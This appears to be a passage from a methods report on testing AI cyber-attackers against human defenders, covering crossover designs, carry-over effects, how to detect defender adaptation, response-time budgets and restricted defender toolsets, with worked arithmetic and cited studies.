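An average over a whole session can hide all of these trends. In Aref and colleagues' game, the attacker also learned, and the share of its moves made at random fell from about 66% in the first ten rounds to 8% in the last ten. The human groups did better than the automated defenders in the first, third and fourth blocks of ten rounds, but worse in the second. These differences were small and the researchers did not test them for significance, but a tester who looked at only one block could have ranked either kind of defender higher, depending on the block.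 Reporting first and second runs separately would show such a trend, and clearing the AI attacker's memory between runs would at least stop it from learning at the same time as the defenders.

### Setting up a crossover

Balancing the order is simple with two attackers, but with three, testers can use either a Latin square or every possible order. *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* recommends a Latin square when a trial compares more than two treatments. For three attackers, this could consist of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each attacker comes first, second and third equally often. But B comes immediately after A in two of these orders and never immediately after C, so anything defenders learn from A mostly affects B. An example in *CrossCarry* (2023), which describes software for analysing crossovers, uses all six possible orders, with two subjects in each.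 Every attacker would then follow every other equally often. Six orders are manageable, but five attackers would require 120, and few defenders could sit through five long runs anyway.

Defenders should not know which attacker they face, and neither should referees where possible. A defender who has read that one AI system beat AISI's hardest range may disconnect machines at the first odd login, but react less drastically to a less famous system. Defenders may still identify the system from its behavior, so testers can ask them to guess after each run and check whether they do better than chance.

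Practice before the scored runs reduces how much defenders learn during them. The practice attacker should be a system that is not part of the comparison, such as Lore or a similar automated tool. Organisers need a rule for when to end practice, for example when the group's average score has not improved over three rounds. The group average is a safer guide than individual scores because chance affects play throughout the 2 hours of each run. One person's scores can appear to level off while they are still improving, or appear to improve when their skill has not changed.

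Restoring the network from snapshots, which are saved copies of every machine, takes care of the stolen passwords, blocked accounts and disconnected machines. But a defender who faces the second attacker on the same network may go straight to the file server where the first intrusion succeeded.

The two scored runs therefore need two networks of similar difficulty. Organisers cannot guarantee that the networks are equally difficult, so they should also balance which attacker appears on which network. This gives four arrangements, because either attacker can come first and the first run can use either network. The 25 defenders in the example do not divide evenly by four, so 28 would be a sensible number, with seven in each arrangement. Any general difference in difficulty then cancels out, just as the effect of practice did.

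Building a second network costs money, so organisers may prefer to alter the first. Nyberg and colleagues built a single network and varied its layout to test whether their automated defenders could cope with changes. A human defender would probably recognise any machines that stayed the same, along with their names, users and weaknesses. A variant for a crossover should at least move the valuable data and change the routes to it.

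### When one attacker prepares the defender for the next

Balanced order removes the effect of practice only if defenders learn equally from both attackers, and they may not. The effect of one run on a later one is called carry-over, and it biases the comparison when it is larger after one attacker than after the other.

In the earlier example, A takes 10 hours and B takes 8. Suppose A is clumsy and sets off many alerts, so a defender who has just faced A has learned a lot and delays B by 3 hours. B leaves few traces, so a defender who has just faced B delays A by only 1 hour. When defenders face A first, A takes 10 hours and B takes 11, so A looks 1 hour faster. When they face B first, B takes 8 hours and A takes 11, so B looks 3 hours faster. On average, B looks 1 hour faster, when it is really 2 hours faster.

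In general, the error is half the difference between the two carry-over effects, which here is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. It favours the attacker that teaches defenders more, because what they learn from it helps them resist the other attacker. With 25 defenders, this error would reduce the chance of detecting that B is better from 80% to about 30%. Adding defenders would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

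People's habits make unequal carry-over likely. Aref and colleagues found that their defenders were more likely to protect the same point again after a successful round than after a failed one. The rounds were short and the game was simple, but an analyst who has just caught an intruder at the file server may well start the next run by watching that server. Whether this helps depends on where the next attacker goes.

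Medical researchers often deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body, an interval they call a washout period. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes a crossover that left 30 minutes between noisy and quiet conditions, and its researchers acknowledged that people usually don't know beforehand how long the interval should be. Half an hour may be enough to recover from noise, and a day off may be enough to recover from a long shift, but neither will make an analyst forget a technique. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that washout is often not feasible in software engineering because participants would have to unlearn what they had just used.

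Organisers can at least limit what defenders learn. They can include both noisy and quiet attackers in the practice runs, so that neither style is new. They can also wait until both scored runs are over before telling defenders how the first attacker got in or whether they caught everything. McCue advises debriefing people immediately, before they forget what happened. Organisers can do this by collecting the defender's account of the run without giving any information in return.

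Testing for carry-over afterwards works poorly at this scale. In the example, defenders who face A first average a total of 21 hours over their two runs, and those who face B first average 19. This 2-hour difference is a sign of unequal carry-over. But each total includes the defender's skill twice, which brings back the noise that the crossover was supposed to remove. With 12 defenders in one order and 13 in the other, the standard error is about 2.8 hours, larger than the effect, so a test that finds no carry-over would be very little evidence that there is none.

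Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments in software engineering and found that only about 3% included carry-over in the statistical analysis, even though all 67 came from publications that cited guidelines on how to do it. The experiments had a median of 21 participants, close to the 25 in the example.

Each defender's first run is free of carry-over from the other attacker, so testers can always analyze those runs alone. This compares separate groups, with 12 or 13 people per attacker instead of the 60 needed in the example, so it will miss most real differences. But if the result clearly points in the opposite direction from the full crossover, testers should suspect carry-over and not rank the two attackers until they have tested them against more first-time defenders.

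## Adaptivity, and how to tell whether it has survived

Limits that make defenders more consistent must also leave them able to adapt. "Adapt" is used narrowly here to mean responding differently to the same event because of what the defender has inferred about this attacker. For example, an analyst adapts if they disconnect a machine after a suspicious login because earlier moves suggested that the intruder was heading for the payroll data, but not if they disconnect it because the alert was red.

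### Reacting, varying and adapting

Anyone with a copy of a defender's playbook could predict each response without knowing who was attacking. The defender can still look adaptive, because the playbook calls for different actions at different moments. The automated defenders that Nyberg and colleagues tested worked the same way. Some had learned what to do by trial and error in a simulator, but they stopped learning before the test, and the same record of alerts always led to the same action.

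People also vary for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Two analysts may disagree about an alert, and the same analyst may judge it differently later in the day.

People and programs can both defend in adaptive or non-adaptive ways. In an experiment in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, people attacked and programs defended. One program used a fixed strategy, another mixed its moves at random in proportions derived from game theory, and two others kept a model of the individual attacker. Testers therefore can't assume that a defence is adaptive just because a person is running it.

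Suppose 20 defenders each face attackers A and B, and the same alert about an office computer appears in every run. Against A, 16 of the 20 isolate the computer, and against B only 6 do. At least ten defenders must have responded differently to the two attackers. If everyone had chosen at random with the same odds each time, a gap this wide would appear in well under 1% of tests, so we can conclude that the defenders adapted.

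Now suppose that 11 of the 20 isolate the computer against A and 11 against B. The total is still 22 isolations, and the defenders still disagree with each other. But knowing which attacker they face does not help predict what a typical defender will do, so this looks like mere variation.

The gap between 16 and 6 is evidence of adaptation only if the event was the same. If A had also set off a second alert on that computer, and the playbook required isolating any machine with two alerts, the playbook would explain the gap. Testers need to match both the wording of the alert and everything the playbook refers to.

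### Adaptation that defenders share

The result of 11 against each attacker can arise in several ways. The same 11 people may have isolated the computer both times because they always do. Or two people may have isolated it both times, nine only against A, and another nine only against B. The other 18 may have had good reasons for changing their response. For example, one may have seen A's technique before and taken it seriously, while another knew B's technique better. These two adapted in opposite directions, so their changes cancel out in the average.

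In the variance model from the previous section, adaptation that most defenders share is part of each attacker's average, while adaptation peculiar to one person is part of the fit between defender and attacker, whose typical size is I. Suppose that isolating the computer delays an attacker by five hours. If 16 of 20 defenders isolate it against A and 6 against B, the average delay is 4 hours for A and 1.5 for B, which shifts the comparison by 2.5 hours. This shift belongs in the result because A's behavior leads most defenders to isolate the computer, and other defenders would probably do the same.

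If nine people isolate only against A and nine only against B, both attackers lose 2.75 hours on average, so the adaptation adds only noise to the comparison. If the adaptation were the only source of fit, the value of I would be about 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example, and a crossover would need about 60 defenders instead of 25.

Without repeated runs of each pairing, testers could not distinguish these 18 people from 18 who had tossed a coin, and could easily see personal responses that aren't there. In medicine, *Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that the common belief that response to treatment depends strongly on the individual patient has no sound statistical basis. Testers should be just as cautious about concluding from a single good run that an analyst has an instinct for one attacker.

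A good limit removes individual adaptation and keeps shared adaptation, which is possible because the two tend to have different causes. Shared adaptation happens when defenders see the same evidence and have the same means of acting on it. Individual adaptation comes from differences between defenders, such as when one has brought a forensic tool that happens to reveal A's activity and another has private notes on B's technique. Giving everyone the same tools and briefing removes many of these differences but leaves the common evidence in place. A rule that nobody may isolate a machine for the first 12 hours would remove both kinds, since many attacks would be over by then.

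The sample-size formula gives a rough idea of how much shared adaptation a limit can remove before the test needs more defenders. In the earlier example, a limit that eliminated I would cut the squared noise from 6.25 to 4. But if it also shrank the difference from 2 hours to less than 1.6, the test would need more defenders than it would without the limit.

Shared adaptation occurs among real people, at least in simple games. In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) had 927 people play 100 rounds of a game based on network defence. In each round, the player chose between two options, equivalent to watching the network or leaving it alone, and a program chose whether to attack. Watching carried a small penalty if no attack came. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three attackers without saying how it behaved.

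| Attacker's behaviour | Rounds in which players watched | Spread between players (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks at random half the time | 82% | 19 points |
| Predicts the player's next move from past moves | 67% | 6 points |
| Attacks at random 2 times in 15 | 47% | 28 points |

Everyone had the same two options, so the differences between the averages must come from what players experienced. Players disagreed most about how often to watch against the attacker that struck 2 times in 15, yet their final scores varied least against it. The researchers had chosen that rate so that watching and not watching would score equally well on average. Disagreement between defenders adds noise to a comparison only when the decision affects the attack, so organisers can leave other decisions unrestricted.

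### The same alert after two histories

Testers could turn the office computer example into an experiment. They would write two histories of an intrusion with the same length and number of alerts. In one, the intruder tries machine after machine without any obvious goal, and in the other it heads straight for the research server. They would randomly assign each defender to one history, show everyone the same final alert, and compare the responses.

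This test can use recorded alerts instead of a live attacker, so it might take each person only an hour. Testers could then recruit far more people than for full runs, which may be necessary if the two histories lead to similar choices. Twenty people per history are plenty if 80% isolate the machine after one history and 30% after the other. If the true figures are 60% and 40%, testers would need about 94 people per history for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

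Testers can check whether adaptivity has survived a limit by running the comparison once in free play and once under the limit. If the results are 80% and 30% in free play but 55% and 55% when defenders have only ten minutes to respond, the time limit has removed the adaptation.

Researchers have run a similar experiment with alarm systems. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) examined how false alarms affect analysts' accuracy and speed. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the software and the alerts, reports that 51 people each judged 50 alerts as true or false. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 43 of the 50 were false for the other 26. These histories differed in how reliable the alarms were, not in how an attacker behaved, but the same method would work with two attackers' histories if everyone received the same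 alert at the end.

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) contains an accidental version of this test. In its experiment, 120 people recruited online defended a simulated network of seven machines. Twelve of them had substantial experience in network security. Each person played seven games of 25 moves and faced the same attacking program, either Beeline or Meander, in all seven. Beeline started with information about the network and went straight for the main server. Meander tried to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

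The two programs attacked in much the same way for the first eight moves. From the second game onwards, the defenders therefore saw much the same opening after different experiences in earlier games, and any who had worked out which attacker they faced could have prepared for it from the start. But over the seven games together, Prebot and colleagues found no significant difference in the defenders' mix of actions during the first ten moves. Differences appeared only from move 11, when the attackers had diverged and even defenders following a fixed rule would have responded differently.

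This is weak evidence against adaptation. The pooled figures include the first game, when nobody had any history, and they count types of action regardless of which machine the defender chose. Other results suggest people did learn something about Beeline. Those who faced it lost fewer points in later games and blocked more of its moves in advance, while those who faced Meander did not clearly improve on either measure. A test that records one response to one alert can miss defenders adapting by changing which machines they protect or by acting before the alert arrives.

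### Changing the attacker partway

Testers could also switch attackers mid-run, giving a second AI system the machines and passwords that the first has captured. Defenders who adapt should eventually start treating the same alerts differently. Some runs should keep the original attacker throughout as a control, because defenders also change their behavior as they get tired or learn the network.

Adaptation takes time, and a switch late in the run may not leave enough. In Moisan and Gonzalez's game, players who faced the attacker that rarely struck watched more than 65% of the time in the first round. That fell to 44% after about 20 rounds, then levelled off. Those 20 rounds took about a minute, but 20 informative alerts in an intrusion might take all day to arrive.

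People may also fail to notice a change. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Four programs followed a simple pattern 90% of the time, such as copying the player's previous move. People won 58% to 67% of rounds against these programs, compared with the third they would have won by guessing. They won 34% against a program that based its moves on its own last change of move and the result of the last round. A tester who used only that program would have wrongly concluded that people can't adapt.

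An attacker that learns may be harder still. The programs in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* looked for and exploited patterns in each player's choices, and the players did not outwit them. If defenders don't respond to a switch of attacker, the limits may be too tight, or the change may have been too subtle for anyone to notice. Trying the same switch in free play would help distinguish these explanations.

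The switch can also make a rigid defence look adaptive. A new attacker triggers new alerts, and defenders following a fixed playbook will respond to them with new actions. Testers should therefore compare only responses to the kinds of alert that occur both before and after the switch.

### People against the best fixed rule

A third approach uses the records of ordinary runs. Testers list each of the defender's decisions with what the defender could see at the time, then search for the fixed rule that best predicts those decisions. The rule might be a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the alert and the machine, leading to an action. Testers then add the attacker's identity to the rule's inputs and check whether its predictions improve.

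In the example of the office computer, the best rule that ignores the attacker always predicts isolation, and is right in 22 of 40 cases. A rule that predicts isolation against A and no isolation against B is right in 30. If 11 people had isolated the computer against each attacker, the best rule would be right in 22 cases whether or not it took the attacker into account. Testers should fit the rule to some defenders and check it on others, since a sufficiently complicated rule can match any set of past choices by chance.

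If a fixed rule predicts defenders poorly, that does not prove they are adapting. Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate one of their automated defenders, and the tree did not fully capture its behaviour, even though the defender followed a fixed rule, because the questions in the tree were too crude. A tree with questions that crude could also mispredict people who follow a fixed rule, and its errors could be mistaken for evidence that they are adapting.

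The opposite mistake is to use a rule that can learn. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* found that a program based on a theory of how people learn from experience made similar decisions to human defenders against two attackers. If testers used such a program as their fixed rule, it would predict the defenders' adaptation too, and the testers would wrongly conclude that there was none. Averages can also mislead. If most alerts have an obvious response, a fixed rule may be right 95% of the time and still fail on the few decisions where defenders need to think about the attacker. Testers should therefore pick out those decisions beforehand.

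All three tests examine the defenders' choices because scores can't show whether the defenders adapted. The five people who defended Nyberg and colleagues' network received almost the same average penalty against two versions of the attacker, although one version did nearly four times as much damage as the other when there was no defence. They may have recognised the more dangerous version and changed their approach, or they may have applied the same sensible rule to both.

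### What a six-point game can show

In an experiment published in October 2026, Aref and colleagues directly studied how people adjust to an automated attacker. They used the game described in the previous section, in which there were six points to protect and half of the 80 participants saw forecasts. The attacker used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which moves succeed.

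Each point held a different amount of data. An attack succeeded only if the defender had protected some other point, and the score was the share of the data that stayed safe. After every round, participants saw where the attacker had struck and their own earnings. The forecasts were probabilities shown on the links between points. They combined the attacker's current preferences with how easy each weakness was to exploit, but did not recommend a move.

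The forecasts came from cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest players do not think about their opponent, and players one level up choose the best reply to them. The researchers treated the attacker as one of the simplest players because it learned from its own rewards without modelling the defender. The forecasts gave people the information they would need to reason one level higher.

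People with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, and people without them 85.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from forecasts was −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The group with forecasts also finished sooner, averaging 378 seconds against 460. The researchers could not tell whether forecasts had helped people think more efficiently or had replaced their thinking. They suggested including some wrong forecasts in a future experiment, since people who simply followed the display would then do worse.

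The clearest result was that people were more likely to protect the same point again after a successful defence than after a failed one. After a success, people with forecasts did so 36% of the time, and people without them 27%. After a failure, the figures were 13% and 8%. Choosing at random would give 17% in every case. The difference between success and failure was far too large to be due to chance, and the automated defenders showed no comparable difference.

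Aref and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory, which holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They acknowledge that a simpler habit, repeating a move that worked and changing one that didn't, would produce the same pattern. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025) describes this habit, called "win-stay, lose-shift", as common among players of rock, paper, scissors.

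Win-stay, lose-shift is in effect a playbook with two rules. It looks adaptive because it uses the result of the last round, but a defender could follow it against every attacker without inferring anything about any of them. The participants did not follow it strictly, since they usually moved even after a success. The researchers are right that people adjusted to outcomes, but all 80 participants faced the same kind of attacker, so the experiment can't show whether their habits would have changed against a different one.

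They also treat the comparison between people and automated defenders as descriptive, because it was not part of one randomised experiment, and they do not claim that participants reasoned as the theory assumes. The map was artificial, the sessions lasted minutes, and the participants were not working SOC analysts. For a follow-up, they recommend professional defenders, random assignment and about 175 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

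The protection score is even weaker evidence of adaptivity than the confidence interval suggests. If attacker and defender both choose among the six points at random, the attacker hits an unprotected point five times in six, and each such hit takes a sixth of the data on average. The defender therefore keeps 31/36 of the data, or 86.1%, about the same as both human groups. People may still have played better than chance, because the attacker's moves became less random as it learned, and a random defender might have done much worse against it in the later rounds. The researchers did not report how a random defender would have scored.

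The six-point game could show adaptivity without being made larger if it had a second attacker. Rock, paper, scissors has only three moves, but Cross and colleagues could see people adapting in it because different people faced different opponents. In the six-point game, one attacker could tend to return to a point where the defender had just blocked it, and the other could tend to avoid that point. Defenders who adapt would repeat a successful choice more often against the first attacker, while those who only follow win-stay, lose-shift would repeat it equally often against both.

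Even this version would test only whether people can learn an opponent's habits when they see every move it makes, whereas a SOC analyst has only ambiguous alerts to learn from. A limit on response time or tools could stop analysts from learning anything from those alerts without affecting how well they play a six-point game.

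## Limits on response time

A response-time budget can be a deadline for each decision, a minimum delay before an action takes effect, a limit on total working time, or turns in which the attacker waits while the defenders think. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* distinguishes the first three in laboratory experiments. Each of the four rules removes a different source of variation between runs and stops defenders from doing something that might have worked.

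### What each rule removes and prevents

A test could require analysts to close, escalate or act on every alert within ten minutes. Without a deadline, one analyst might spend an hour on an alert that another would settle in two minutes, so the attacker's head start would depend on who was on duty. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of face recognition, defends time limits because they reduce differences in how long people spend on a task and discourage over-analysis, although real operators seldom face such strict limits.

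Limits on response time leave little room for slow investigation. An analyst might see an odd login at nine, a large file copy at eleven and a connection to an unfamiliar address at one. Each has an innocent explanation, and only someone who goes back through the morning's records will link them. With ten minutes per alert, most analysts would probably close all three. Organisers can soften the rule by accepting "keep watching" as a decision.

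Some people will also miss the deadline, which *Risk, time pressure and selection effects* identifies as a threat to the validity of such experiments. If testers discard the late decisions, the ones left will be those made by the quickest analysts or about the easiest alerts. Testers need a rule, written beforehand, for what happens when time runs out.

A minimum delay postpones the effect of a defender's decision. If the range holds back every action for 15 minutes, a defender who disables an account at 2:00 cuts the attacker off at 2:15. The delay is the same for everyone, so quick analysts still stop the attacker sooner than slow ones. Counting the delay from the alert instead removes that difference. If every response to a 2:00 alert takes effect at 2:30, it doesn't matter whether the analyst decided at 2:05 or 2:25. The delay can represent the time a real SOC spends getting approval.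 It leaves defenders time to think, but they can't interrupt an intruder in the middle of a move.

A total allowance might give defenders 120 minutes of working time per run, to use as they like. This equalises effort and still permits slow investigation, because an analyst can dismiss easy alerts in seconds and spend an hour on a strange one. *The BCD of response time analysis* describes an experiment in which people with one time limit for a whole set of tasks spent more time on the harder ones. However, defenders with a total allowance can't watch constantly. Over a 15-hour attack, 120 minutes comes to eight minutes an hour, and a team that uses it all early leaves the rest of the attack undefended.

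False alarms also use up the defenders' time allowance. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, the group with 86% false alarms took 40% longer than the group with 50%. At that pace, defenders would get through only as many alerts in 120 minutes as they would in 86 minutes at the lower false alarm rate. An attacker that floods the SOC with decoys has earned this advantage, but the organisers should keep their own background alerts equally frequent in every run.

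Simulations often use turns. In CybORG, a network simulator described in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), automated attackers and defenders act step by step. Aref and colleagues used rounds in their game with human defenders. Defenders who saw forecasts played faster, but this gave them no advantage because the attacker made as many moves against them as against the others.

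Turn-based play removes all the variation that comes from how fast people think, and defenders lose no time by reading old logs. But they no longer have to weigh containing an attack early against investigating further, which is a large part of an incident responder's job.

### Attackers whose speed can change

An AI attacker can be far faster than the people it faces. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without its source code. AISI estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

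This speed depends on the hardware and the token budget as well as the model. Zorz gives a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, or about 4.7 million an hour. On hardware that processed tokens at half that rate, the same attack could take up to 31 hours, and defenders would have up to twice as long to respond between moves. A larger token budget can also slow an attacker by letting it reason for longer before it acts. Two institutes could therefore test the same model against equally good defenders and get different results. They should at least publish the token budget and the processing speed.

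In a long run, a limit written for one analyst may also end up applying to several. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) cites a working day of 10.5 hours for active-duty military cyber defenders. Even the faster model's median run on Zero Energy would last longer than that. If each new analyst got a new allowance of 120 minutes, slower attackers would face more defensive work in total. The team should therefore share one allowance for the whole run.

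Turn-based play avoids both problems. The attacker has to wait for its turn no matter how fast its hardware is, and organisers can freeze the range overnight so that the same analyst finishes the run. But turns hide the attacker's speed, which may be part of the danger. The two models that succeeded on Zero Energy worked at very different speeds, yet they would look equally dangerous in a turn-based test if they needed the same number of moves and were equally easy to detect.

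Organisers could compromise by allowing the attacker a set number of moves for the time defenders spend, such as one move for every five minutes. Slow defenders would then be at a disadvantage, as they would in real time, but the laboratory's hardware would not affect the result. The rate should reflect how fast the testers expect attackers to be in practice. Since that is partly a guess, they should try more than one rate.

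### How a budget can reverse the ranking

We compare two invented attackers. Attacker A needs 20 minutes to get from its first alert to its objective, and defenders notice it in 90% of runs. Attacker B needs three hours but is quieter, so defenders notice it in only 40% of runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that defenders who notice an attack do so at the first alert, and that containment always works if it comes in time.

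| Time from notice to containment | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 100% |

With a 10-minute delay, defenders stop either attacker whenever they notice it, so the quiet one looks much more dangerous. With a 60-minute delay, A finishes 40 minutes before containment, even though nearly all the defenders notice it. With a four-hour delay, the test can't distinguish the two attackers.

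Turn-based tests produce the same results as tests with the shortest response delay. If defenders can contain an intruder before its next move, A succeeds in 10% of runs regardless of its speed. Testers who used only turn-based tests would rank B as the greater threat, which would be wrong for any SOC that takes an hour to respond.

The ranking also reverses if defenders are equally likely to notice at any point in the attack, rather than always at the first alert. With a 10-minute delay, A succeeds in 55% of runs and B in 62%. With a 60-minute delay, A always succeeds, as before, and B succeeds in 73% of runs. The ranking now switches at a delay of just under 12 minutes, and testers would struggle to rank the attackers near that point. They would need about 700 runs of each attacker for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 55% and 62%, compared with around a dozen for the difference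 between 10% and 60%.

*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports a similar reversal in simulation, although it was caused by the length of the game and the defender was automated. A simple program that restored compromised machines defended a network in CybORG against two attackers, B-line and Meander, which have the same names as the two that Prebot and colleagues used. In 30-step games, the defender lost more points to B-line (58) than to Meander (44), but in 100-step games it lost more to Meander (193) than to B-line (184). The reversal also depended on the defender, since a second one, trained by reinforcement learning, lost more points to B-line than to Meander at every length.

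Testers should therefore choose several time budgets before they see any scores, and report results for each. At least one budget should be shorter than the time the fastest attacker needs to reach its objective, and at least one should be longer. A single success rate would not show that A is the greater threat to a slow SOC and B to a fast one.

Separate runs for three budgets would triple the cost of an already expensive test. Testers can sometimes get several results from one run by delaying the first containment by the longest time being tested. If the defenders order it at minute 2 and the attacker reaches its objective at minute 20, containment would have stopped the attack after a 10-minute delay but not after a 30-minute one. This works only if the containment would have shut the attacker out completely, since both sides would have played on differently after a partial one. Defenders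 who expect a long delay may also give the order sooner, on weaker evidence.

### Time pressure and accuracy

There is little evidence about how deadlines affect security analysts. Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks designed to imitate network monitoring, and considered all three oversimplified. The participants in *Cry Wolf* judged realistic alerts, but without a time limit. They took a median of 15.6 minutes over 50 alerts, or about 19 seconds each, so a deadline of ten minutes per alert would hardly have affected them. Such a deadline matters when an alert requires investigation, which their task did not include.

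*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) is the closest controlled study. Its 24 volunteers, from the staff of a US Air Force base and the local population, watched a display of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. When the newest entry matched one already shown, they had three seconds to press a key. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to displays that updated 8 or 16 times a minute, with matches in 5% or 20% of the updates.

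Volunteers caught 88.8% of the matches at the slower pace and 66.5% at the faster one. When the display was fast and matches were rare, they caught only 56%. False alarms stayed below 1%, so the faster pace made people miss matches without making them report many false ones. In a test of AI attackers, such misses would help the attacker. However, the faster display both doubled the number of judgements and halved the time for each, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a deadline.

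Experiments on other kinds of work also found that people make more mistakes when hurried. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, and most of the extra errors were missed items. In *Email fraud*, people judging suspicious emails made slightly fewer correct decisions under pressure. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reports that accuracy on a reasoning test was 0.35 standard deviations lower with a 20-minute limit than with unlimited time, even though 20 minutes was comfortable for most people.

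*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* is the most relevant of these to slow investigation. Participants first answered medical questions unaided and without a time limit, then answered them again using a search system for medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high time pressure. An analyst who has time to read an alert but not to follow it up may similarly lose most of the benefit of the tools.

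### Time pressure, consistency and habit

A deadline makes people spend similar amounts of time, but it may not make them perform similarly. In the first 30 minutes of the experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, detection rates varied more between volunteers at the faster pace, whether matches were rare or frequent. In the last ten minutes they varied less. Each of the four groups had only six people, and scores near 100% leave little room for variation, so this is weak evidence either way.

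*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* measured how often people changed their answer after seeing an automated system's answer. They did so on 17.7% of trials under high time pressure and 14.8% under low, and the spread between people was almost the same in both conditions. If analysts behave like this, a tight deadline would make them rely more on the monitoring software's ratings. They would then act more like a scripted defender, but would still differ from each other about as much as before.

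Time pressure can also push people back into old routines. In *Oops, I did it again*, Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues (2004) found that participants wrongly fell back on a learned routine in more than 70% of their choices under a severe time limit, and in more than 30% under a mild one. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people choose repeatedly among four options with unknown rewards, either with 400 milliseconds per choice or with no time limit. Under the limit, the odds that people would repeat their last choice were 40% higher, and their choices were less varied. Whether they repeated a choice also depended less on the reward it had just given. If a deadline had this effect on a SOC, defenders would become more predictable because they responded less to the attacker. Testers could then mistake a loss of adaptivity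 for an improvement in repeatability.

But 400 milliseconds is far shorter than ten minutes. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment in which heavily practised habits resurfaced only when people had to respond very quickly. With more than 600 milliseconds, people with four days of practice did no worse than people with almost none. The testing method also matters. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training, tested them for habits in two different ways, and got different results.

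Interviews may be a better guide to what happens over minutes and hours. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 experienced incident responders for *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*. Under time pressure, the responders gather just enough evidence to start containment, which gives them time for a deeper analysis. They also build a provisional story about the attack from a few clues, so they still draw inferences about the attacker, but from less evidence.

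Organisers could allow for this way of working by combining two of the rules. They could set a short deadline for a first, reversible step, such as isolating one machine, and a separate allowance of working minutes for the investigation that follows. Defenders would then all make their first move at about the same time and still have time to find out if their first guess was wrong.

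## Restricted toolsets

A restricted toolset is a fixed list of the information defenders may see and the actions they may take. Organisers can set the two parts separately, and each restricts play in a different way.

### What defenders see and what they may do

Limits on information determine which attacks a defender can tell apart. If every analyst works from the same dashboard of alerts and nobody may log in to a machine to investigate, an analyst who knows how to search a machine's memory for hidden programs has the same evidence as one who doesn't. This removes some of the variation between defenders, but it may also remove information they need to adapt. If the dashboard reports a suspicious login without its source, a login from the next office looks the same as one from another continent, so defenders can't respond to the two differently, however many actions are available to them.

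A restricted toolset limits how defenders can act on what they learn. An analyst who works out that the intruder is using one stolen password would normally reset it, which disturbs almost nobody. If the analyst can only shut machines down, the choice is between switching off everything the password opens and leaving the intruder alone. The restriction also rules out some plans, such as planting a false password and waiting for the intruder to try it.

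Even a short list of actions can allow many strategies. If defenders can leave each of 20 machines alone, isolate it or shut it down, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, even ignoring timing. Most of them are pointless, so the count is a poor measure of defenders' freedom. Defenders have a useful choice only if different attackers call for different combinations and they can get some hint from the dashboard about which one is needed. Without that hint, extra actions mostly add guesswork, which makes results less repeatable.

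The list also has to cover tools from outside the range, including private notes, search engines and AI assistants. *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026) describes such a limit on Standoff Defend, a training range from the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The company planned to add attacks by AI agents in the last quarter of 2026, along with an AI assistant for the defenders. The assistant would help analysts write queries and understand the answers, but the analysts would test their own theories about the attack. Organisers comparing attackers would also need to keep the same version of the assistant throughout, since an upgrade halfway would strengthen the defence against later attackers.

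### Five people with two commands

Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, published in September 2026, shows what people can do with a very small toolset. Its 37 virtual machines made up the network of an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Simulated staff exchanged emails and opened files. A simulated administrator sometimes connected to other machines and ran commands on them, as an intruder does.

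Lore had two hours per run, roughly the time it needed to reach its goals on an undefended network. Before each run, the researchers restored every machine from a snapshot and let the network settle for half an hour. They used two versions of Lore. The guided version ignored any machine not on the fastest route from its entry point to the payroll server. The exploratory version chose its targets more randomly and had more techniques.

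Three people defended against the guided version and two against the exploratory one. All five could see only the monitoring software's dashboard, and they acted through a web form with two commands. One shut a machine down, and the other isolated it by blocking traffic between it and other parts of the network, though it could still communicate with machines in its own part. Neither command could bring a machine back, so a mistake lasted until the end of the run.

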